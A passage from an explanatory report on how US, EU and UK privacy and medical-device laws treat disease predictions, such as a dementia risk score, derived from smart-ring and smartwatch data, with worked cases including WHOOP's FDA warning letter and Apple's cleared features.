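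The Act's definition of "collect" may matter even more. It includes to "infer" or "derive" health data, so calculating a dementia score counts as collecting new health data. The company needs Palmer's consent unless the score is necessary for a service she asked for, and it would be hard to argue that sleep tracking requires a dementia score. If the company's published health-data policy doesn't mention disease prediction, it must also disclose the new purpose and get her agreement first. In Washington, her acceptance of sleep tracking in 2022 would probably not cover a dementia score in 2026.

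The Act has a gap for workplace programmes because it doesn't protect people "acting in an employment context". An employer that gives its staff smart rings might argue that the Act doesn't protect the staff who wear them, but an employee who wears the ring at home overnight could reply that they aren't acting in an employment context while asleep.

California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that inferences a company makes about a consumer can be personal information, which the consumer may ask to see. A consumer could use this right to find out that a company has scored their disease risk, though the company would not have to reveal the algorithm it used.

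### Neural-data laws and what they leave out

Several states have passed laws on neural data, mainly with EEG devices and brain implants in mind. Their definitions differ in ways that matter for disease prediction:

- Colorado's 2024 law covers signals from the whole nervous system, but only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, for identification. A company that analyses EEG only to predict dementia might fall outside this part of the law, although Colorado separately protects data that reveal a health condition.
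- California's 2024 law doesn't require this purpose, but it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A dementia risk calculated from the pulse would not be neural data.
- Montana's 2025 law excludes physical effects of brain activity, such as movement and breathing rate, which are among the things a ring or watch records.
- Connecticut's law, in force since July 2026, covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord).

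These laws could therefore protect a headband's recording more than a ring's, even if both led to the same prediction. This difference is partly justified, since brain signals predicted neurological disease best in the SleepFM study and might reveal other mental states. But a customer with a high predicted risk of dementia has the same interest in keeping that prediction private whichever sensor the company used.

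Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Vermont's new law, H. 814, recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" but doesn't provide a way to enforce it or explain what companies must do.

### Whether a prediction is health data in Europe

The GDPR forbids companies from using health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Its explanatory text lists "disease risk" and the body's physiological state as examples of health data, whatever the source of the information. This strongly suggests that a dementia risk score counts as health data, and three Court of Justice rulings on inferred data support that conclusion.

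In 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish details about their partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the court held that data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, by comparison or deduction, get the same protection as data that state it.

In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of people on other websites, the court added that the sensitive information doesn't have to be correct and that the company doesn't have to be trying to obtain it.

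In 2024 the court considered orders for non-prescription medicines that a German pharmacy sold through Amazon. It held that an order was health data about the customer, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else, because a reasonable probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough.

None of these cases involved a machine-learning forecast, but the rulings answer the main objection to treating forecasts as health data, which is that they are often wrong. In the earlier example of a rare disease, 96% of flagged customers never developed it. Under the court's reasoning, an incorrect flag would almost certainly still be health data about the customer, who could ask to see it, dispute it or have it deleted.

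Companies complain that this broad reading makes it hard to tell where the category ends, because a supermarket receipt, a late bedtime or a low step count can also suggest something about health. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited the special protection to data that reveal sensitive facts directly, but the Commission removed that change before publishing its proposal.

### Britain

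Palmer lives in Leeds, where the UK's own version of the GDPR applies. Its definitions are nearly the same as the EU's, but EU rulings made since Brexit do not bind British courts. The UK regulator's guidance has treated an inference as sensitive if the company can make it with reasonable certainty or intends to treat someone differently because of it. An "educated guess" alone does not qualify. A weak dementia score that a company never acts on might therefore have less protection in the UK than in the EU.

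Britain is stricter on re-identification. Since 2018 it has been a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the company responsible for them. The law provides defences, including one for researchers who test whether the de-identification works.

### A ring maker sells nameless pulse data

Suppose a smart-ring maker replaces 100,000 customers' names with codes and keeps the key that links them. It then sells a year of their nightly pulse recordings, with age and sex, to a firm that scores each recording with a model for predicting dementia. The ring maker later buys the scores to show to its customers.

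The table compares the EU with Washington and with a US state that has no privacy law covering the ring maker.

| Step | State without such a law | Washington | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the names | Allowed | Allowed with adequate safeguards | Still a use of personal health data, which needs a legal basis |
| Selling the file | Generally allowed unless it breaks a promise or the FTC's breach rule | Needs each customer's signed authorisation if the file doesn't pass the test for de-identified data | Normally needs explicit consent, and customers must know about the recipients |
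| Scoring the coded recordings | Mostly unregulated | Depends on whether anyone can reasonably link them to a customer | Depends on whether the buyer can reasonably identify the customers |
| Adding the scores to named accounts | Limited mainly by the company's promises | Needs consent, unless the customer requested the service | Needs a valid reason to use health data, normally explicit consent |

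Under Washington law, the ring maker will struggle to show that the file is de-identified while it keeps the key, because the key lets it connect every recording to a named account. Destroying the key would strengthen its case, but the company could then no longer add the scores to people's accounts or find the recordings of customers who withdraw.

In the EU, whether a de-identified file counts as personal data in a buyer's hands depends on what else the buyer has. A start-up with no other recordings and no access to the re-identification key may be able to treat the file as anonymous. If the buyer is a hospital group with named ECGs and pulse recordings from some of the same people, the file is much more likely to be personal data. A contract that forbids re-identification would help the buyer's case, but a private contract doesn't guarantee that re-identification is illegal or practically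 impossible, and the Court of Justice of the EU has paid more attention to those two questions.

A judge would also need evidence on how well a year of pulse recordings identifies someone, and little exists. Tang and colleagues tested smartwatch data across several days, but used only six seconds of it at a time. Lawyers for each side could cite real experiments, but none that tested the file in dispute.

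The firm's business plan may settle whether its recordings are anonymous before the science does. If the firm wants to improve its model, it needs to know which customers later develop dementia. That would require linking the coded recordings to medical records, as the Stanford team did for SleepFM. Recordings that can still be linked in this way are harder to call anonymous.

### Wellness data under the European Health Data Space

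The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, requires organisations that hold health data to make them available for approved "secondary uses", meaning uses other than the person's own care. The rules for most kinds of data start in March 2029. They cover data from wellness apps and apply to the companies that make the apps, although very small firms are generally exempt. A dementia researcher in the EU may then be able to obtain wearable data without buying them.

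A researcher or company will have to apply to a public body for a permit. Scientific research and training an algorithm for a health product both qualify. The applicant normally receives anonymised data. If the applicant can show that anonymised data aren't enough, it may use pseudonymised data, but only inside a secure system from which it can't download individual records. The applicant must not try to identify anyone.

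The regulation also forbids anyone from using the data to set a person's insurance terms, decide on job offers or target advertising. This ban applies whether or not Palmer understood a consent form.

People will not have to consent to secondary use of their data, but they can opt out. If most customers never change the default setting, researchers will get a more representative dataset than they would by asking each person, and it will include people who would have refused if asked. A smart ring company may also have to supply data it had hoped to keep as a commercial advantage, though the regulation includes protections for trade secrets.

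The permit system applies to requests made under the regulation and doesn't replace the GDPR's rules for a private sale like the one above. The system wouldn't cover the data that a British company holds on Palmer, because Britain is outside it.

### A veto in New York and bills in Congress

In January 2025, New York's legislature approved the New York Health Information Privacy Act, a bill stricter in some ways than Washington's law. Companies would have needed authorisation for most uses of health data that weren't strictly necessary for a service. They would have had to wait at least 24 hours after someone opened an account before asking, so that people wouldn't make the decision while hurrying to start using a new product. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in December 2025, saying that its broad scope would create uncertainty about which information it covered.

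Republican Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. It would create protections similar to HIPAA's for health data held by apps and wearable makers. Three Democratic senators had proposed the MIND Act two months earlier. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, that bill would direct the FTC to study data that can reveal thoughts and emotions, and would create a federal definition of neural data. The firm reported in 2026 that the bill had not advanced.

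Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends on January 3, 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. To become law, it would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The dispute over stricter rules

Businesses argue that if the law treats a coded file like a named one, companies have less reason to remove the names. Under such a rule, a start-up that only studies how pulse changes with age, and cannot identify anyone, would have many of the same duties as the company that holds the customers' names. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supports the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, says the GDPR has become a "law of everything" for the digital economy.

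That argument has merit, but the EDPS v SRB ruling already gives such a start-up some relief. The remaining complaint is about uncertainty and who interprets the rules. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council for removing the Commission's definition, and predicts that regulators who have interpreted the GDPR broadly will interpret any new exemptions narrowly.

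Researchers worry that strict consent rules could leave them with small or unrepresentative datasets. Suppose 30% of a ring company's customers sign the authorisation Washington requires for selling their data, and 70% of those who signed renew it each year. By the third year, the company could make new sales of data from only about 15% of the original customers. Washington's law avoids part of this problem by exempting public-interest research overseen by an independent ethics board, but it does not exempt a company's own product development.

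Supporters of strict rules point out that many legal protections depend on the definition of personal data. If Palmer's recordings stop being personal data for the buyer, she loses her rights to access the buyer's copy and have it deleted, and the GDPR's security rules no longer apply to that copy. If researchers later find a better way to match pulse recordings, copies made under the looser rules will already exist. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed an early Council draft that dropped the Commission's change to the definition in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

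Some critics think consent and definitions are the wrong place to start. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) argue that people have stronger claims to protection for brain data than for text or images, partly because clinics and research institutions have traditionally governed brain data closely. They suggest thinking in terms of stewardship and collective governance instead of ownership. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argues in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that rules must cover whole systems of devices, models and business practices as well as each person's data. The group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it worries about are still unevenly developed.

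Another proposal is to treat companies as fiduciaries, which would oblige them to act in their customers' interests whatever the terms of service allow. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued for such a duty for digital companies in general. Davis Wright Tremaine also cites the objection by Lina Khan and David Pozen that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders when their interests conflict. In the ring maker's sale, for example, the shareholders gain and the customers bear the risk.

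The dispute over the EU definition of personal data has little effect on what a ring company can infer about its own customers. When Palmer's ring company runs a dementia model on her named account, the data are personal under both the Commission's wording and the Council's. Her protection then depends on whether the company must get her consent before calculating the score and whether anyone enforces that duty.

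## When a disease prediction is regulated as a medical device

If the company that makes Ruth Palmer's ring tells her that she is likely to develop dementia, the software that makes the prediction may count as a medical device. The company would then generally need evidence that the prediction works before selling the software. Whether device law applies depends mainly on the product's intended use, meaning what its maker wants people to use it for. The risk of harm determines how strict the rules are.

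Medical device law protects privacy only incidentally. US regulators check that a connected device is secure against hackers, but not whether its maker sells the data or trains other models on it. They also check accuracy, but this doesn't protect privacy, because a dementia score is worth more to an insurer if it is reliable.

### Wellness products and medical devices in the United States

Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other uses. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any of these purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, also does not intend to check some low-risk products, even if they might technically be devices. *General Wellness* (2026), nonbinding FDA guidance revised on January 6, describes which ones.

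To count as general wellness, a product must be low-risk, which rules out implants, lasers and anything that pierces the skin, and its maker must intend it only for that use. Most rings and watches are low-risk, so whether they qualify depends on what the company claims they are for.

A company can promote "sleep management" freely if it doesn't mention disease. It can also mention certain chronic diseases if it words the claim cautiously. One FDA example is a product that promotes healthy sleep habits that "may help reduce the risk for developing type 2 diabetes".

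The main change in 2026 is that a wearable can estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose and still be a wellness product if it doesn't pierce the skin, guide medical treatment or replace an authorised device. If its figures look like those a doctor would use, the company must have validated them, but its own tests can be enough and the FDA sets no minimum accuracy.

The app may also suggest that seeing a health professional could help when a reading is outside the wellness range, but it must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or use a clinical threshold. A product loses its wellness status if the company calls it "medical grade" or refers to specific diseases in its advertising or app. That last rule is hard to reconcile with the diabetes example, and Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns of ambiguities in the revision.

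Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. McGuireWoods' *Signaling More Flexibility, FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness* describes a material expansion of what can avoid device regulation, while Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the FDA did not rewrite its policy wholesale. WHOOP's case shows that the change was large for blood pressure, at least.

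### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

In May 2025 WHOOP launched Blood Pressure Insights, which gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The feature uses an optical sensor, and users must first calibrate it with an ordinary cuff. On July 14 the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), stating that it was selling an unauthorised medical device.

WHOOP argued that its blood pressure feature was wellness software and carried a notice that it did not diagnose anything. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of the notice. The agency judges intended use partly from a product's design and marketing. WHOOP's app showed the result on a green, yellow and orange gauge, its website advertised "medical-grade" insights, and some people were already using the feature to monitor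 their high blood pressure.

The FDA also rejected the idea that the feature was low-risk. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone whose blood pressure is dangerously high. If a doctor then got a high reading, the doctor and patient might both blame it on nervousness at the clinic and delay treatment.

WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the letter "regulatory overreach" and pointed out that companies may offer heart-rate and breathing measurements for wellness (Fitt Insider, *WHOOP, FDA Clash Over Wellness Wearables*, 2025). In *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025), Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that less than a month earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Congress he would like all Americans to use wearables. In August, WHOOP refused to disable the feature (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure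 Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025).

The FDA's revised guidance then included a hypothetical wrist device, very similar to WHOOP's, that tracks recovery and reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. The agency now considers such a product low-risk if its maker has validated the blood-pressure values and makes no medical claims. On June 17, 2026, the agency wrote in a closing letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". It cited both WHOOP's changes and the new guidance but did not list the changes, so it is unclear whether the changes or the guidance mattered more.

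WHOOP says it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. The closing letter doesn't assess the feature's accuracy. The FDA states in its guidance that treating a product as general wellness does not establish that it is safe or effective.

### Features that went through review

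Apple asked the FDA to clear two features that notify watch users of a possible illness. To get clearance, a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Apple compared its sleep apnoea feature to a similar one from Samsung, and its high blood pressure feature to hospital software that looks for a heart-muscle disease in ECGs.

Apple (2024) describes the apnoea study, and the FDA (2025) published a summary of the blood-pressure study with its clearance letter:

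| | Sleep apnoea | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | September 2024 | September 2025 |
| Signal | Wrist movement | Optical pulse |
| Condition | Moderate or severe apnoea | Average of at least 130 (upper figure) or 80 (lower figure) |
| People in the main study | 1,448 | 1,863 |
| Sensitivity | 66.3% | 41.2% |
| Sensitivity for more serious cases | 89.1% | 53.7% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 92.3% |

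Every 30 days, the apnoea feature checks the user's overnight breathing data and sends a notification if at least half the nights show elevated disturbances. Apple favoured specificity because a test repeated every month has many chances to raise a false alarm. As a result, the feature detected only 43% of moderate cases. Apple estimates that 10% of adults worldwide have moderate or severe apnoea. If the same is true of users, about 83% of notifications would be correct. In the study, everyone wrongly flagged had at least mild apnoea.

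The blood-pressure feature misses more than half of people with high blood pressure. A review by PMDA, Japan's device regulator, lists 243 correct notifications, 100 false ones and 331 people with the condition who were not notified. The targets set in advance were modest, at 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

About 71% of the notifications in the study were correct, but nearly a third of the participants had high blood pressure. In a group where only 10% had it, about 37% of notifications would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. In a two-year study with six separate 30-day checks, specificity was 86%, so about 14% of people without high blood pressure received a notification.

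These figures are modest, but they are public, and Apple must tell users that getting no notification doesn't mean they are healthy.

### Where a dementia forecast would fall

Both Apple features look for a condition that the user already has. A forecast of future disease raises a harder question, and the answer could depend on how the company words it. The table applies the FDA's guidance to messages that Palmer might receive if she lived in the United States:

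| Message | Probable status |
|---|---|
| "Your bedtimes were less regular this month" | Wellness |
| "Your readings are outside your usual range. Talking to a health professional may help" | Wellness |
| "Your brain-fitness score is 62 out of 100" | Unclear |
| "You may have sleep apnoea" | Device |
| "You have a raised ten-year risk of dementia" | Almost certainly a device |

The last message is about Palmer's own risk of a named disease, which goes well beyond the general statement that good sleep may help prevent diabetes. The legal definition of a device covers products for preventing disease as well as diagnosing it, so the forecast could be a device even if, as a company might argue, it doesn't diagnose anything. It is hard to see why Palmer would want the forecast except to prevent or prepare for the illness.

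The brain-fitness score is harder to classify. The FDA accepts "mental acuity" as a wellness purpose, so a company could convert a dementia model's output to a scale from 0 to 100 and never mention dementia. The FDA could still treat the product as a device, since it considers design as well as labeling, but it would first have to learn what the model predicts.

Apple could check for apnoea with two nights of home testing, but a company seeking clearance for the dementia forecast would need ten years of follow-up or old recordings. Those recordings, such as the UK Biobank's week of wrist movement data, may come from different sensors than those in today's rings. The company would also have trouble finding an equivalent product, and might have to use the FDA's separate route for new types of device, as Samsung did for apnoea.

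### Software under European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is clearer about forecasts because its definition of a medical device explicitly includes "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease. A smart ring company that told customers their dementia risk would find it hard to argue that the feature had no medical purpose. However, the regulation does not cover software for lifestyle and well-being, and a product's status depends largely on the purpose its maker states, so renaming the score could help a company avoid regulation in Europe too.

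If the software is a device, its class determines who checks it. A maker can certify most class I products itself. For classes IIa, IIb and III, it needs an independent assessor called a notified body. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and it is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that this leaves almost no medical software in class I.

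In December 2025 the Commission proposed changing Rule 11 to match the class more closely to the clinical risk, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Baker McKenzie expects some software to move to a lower class, so it would no longer need a notified body (*The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). Solicitors Journal argues instead that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above (*EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*). The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, and Redacción Médica reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026 (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The Council must also agree before the proposal becomes law.

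Britain's medical device rules are still based on an older EU directive and let manufacturers place much medical software in the lowest risk class.

### The AI Act's duties for medical AI

If a medical device uses AI and needs assessment by a notified body, the AI Act treats it as high-risk. Its maker will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, provide for human oversight and meet accuracy requirements. If a change to Rule 11 moved a dementia score into class I, its maker would avoid these added duties as well as the independent assessment.

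The duties don't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2, 2028, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them by a year. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI.

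The AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply to medical devices in their present form. Under the Commission's device proposal, described in Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, medical devices would move to another part of the Act's list of regulated products, and the high-risk duties would apply to them only if the Commission added those duties through a further act. Even without that change, the 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit the AI Act where a sector's own law has similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

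Supporters can fairly argue that two overlapping assessments of the same product would add cost without making it safer. But device law covers only products with a medical purpose, so neither set of medical rules would apply to a dementia model that a company sells as a wellness score.

### Scores that the customer never sees

A company can also avoid device law by calculating a risk and not telling the customer. Such scores already exist inside products. In Apple's blood-pressure feature, the watch gives each usable pulse recording a hypertension risk score and the phone combines these scores, but the user sees at most a notification. The FDA reviewed this feature because it sends notifications about a disease.

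Suppose Palmer's ring company instead runs a dementia model on all its customers and uses the scores to decide who sees advertisements for memory supplements. The purpose is advertising, so the model is probably not a medical device in the United States or Europe. If the company uses the scores to choose which customers get advice about regular bedtimes, the purpose is closer to preventing disease, and a regulator might consider the model a device. But the FDA built its case against WHOOP on the company's website, an article, a letter and two meetings. If a company doesn't disclose its scores, a regulator may never learn that they exist.

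Device regulators have some reason to care less about hidden scores, since a customer can't be wrongly reassured by a number she never sees. But hiding the score makes the privacy problem worse, because Palmer can't use her legal rights to see or dispute a score she doesn't know exists.

The US wellness rules can also give companies a reason to withhold what they know from customers. A company that calculates that a customer has a raised risk of dementia could avoid medical device review by telling her only that seeing a health professional may be helpful. Her doctor wouldn't know what to look for, but the company would still have the risk score on file.

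### More warnings or better-tested ones

Supporters of lighter rules point out that many people are ill without knowing it. Apple cites research suggesting that up to 80% of sleep apnoea cases are undiagnosed, and high blood pressure often causes no symptoms. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension* reports that the watch's hypertension feature should notify about 1 million people in its first year. If strict rules had kept it off the market, those people might have found out about their condition later or not at all.

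According to FDA records, the agency cleared Apple's apnoea feature in about five months and its blood-pressure feature in less than seven. The research, such as recruiting 1,499 people and testing each of them at home, is probably a larger burden than the review. Apple can easily afford this, but a small company might not, so strict rules could leave health features to the largest firms.

Critics reply that a warning helps only if it is right often enough. Even a cleared feature can cause needless worry and medical visits. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *An Apple (Watch) a Day* describes a 2020 case study in which notifications about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, led to repeated, unproductive visits to doctors and emergency rooms. If the FDA hasn't reviewed a feature, customers may not know how often it is wrong, because the agency's wellness guidance doesn't require a company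 to publish its tests.

The case for lighter rules is strongest for measurements that people can check themselves. Someone worried by WHOOP's blood pressure estimate can check it within minutes using an inexpensive cuff, although someone who gets a falsely reassuring estimate has no reason to check. Palmer has no similar way to check a ten-year dementia forecast.
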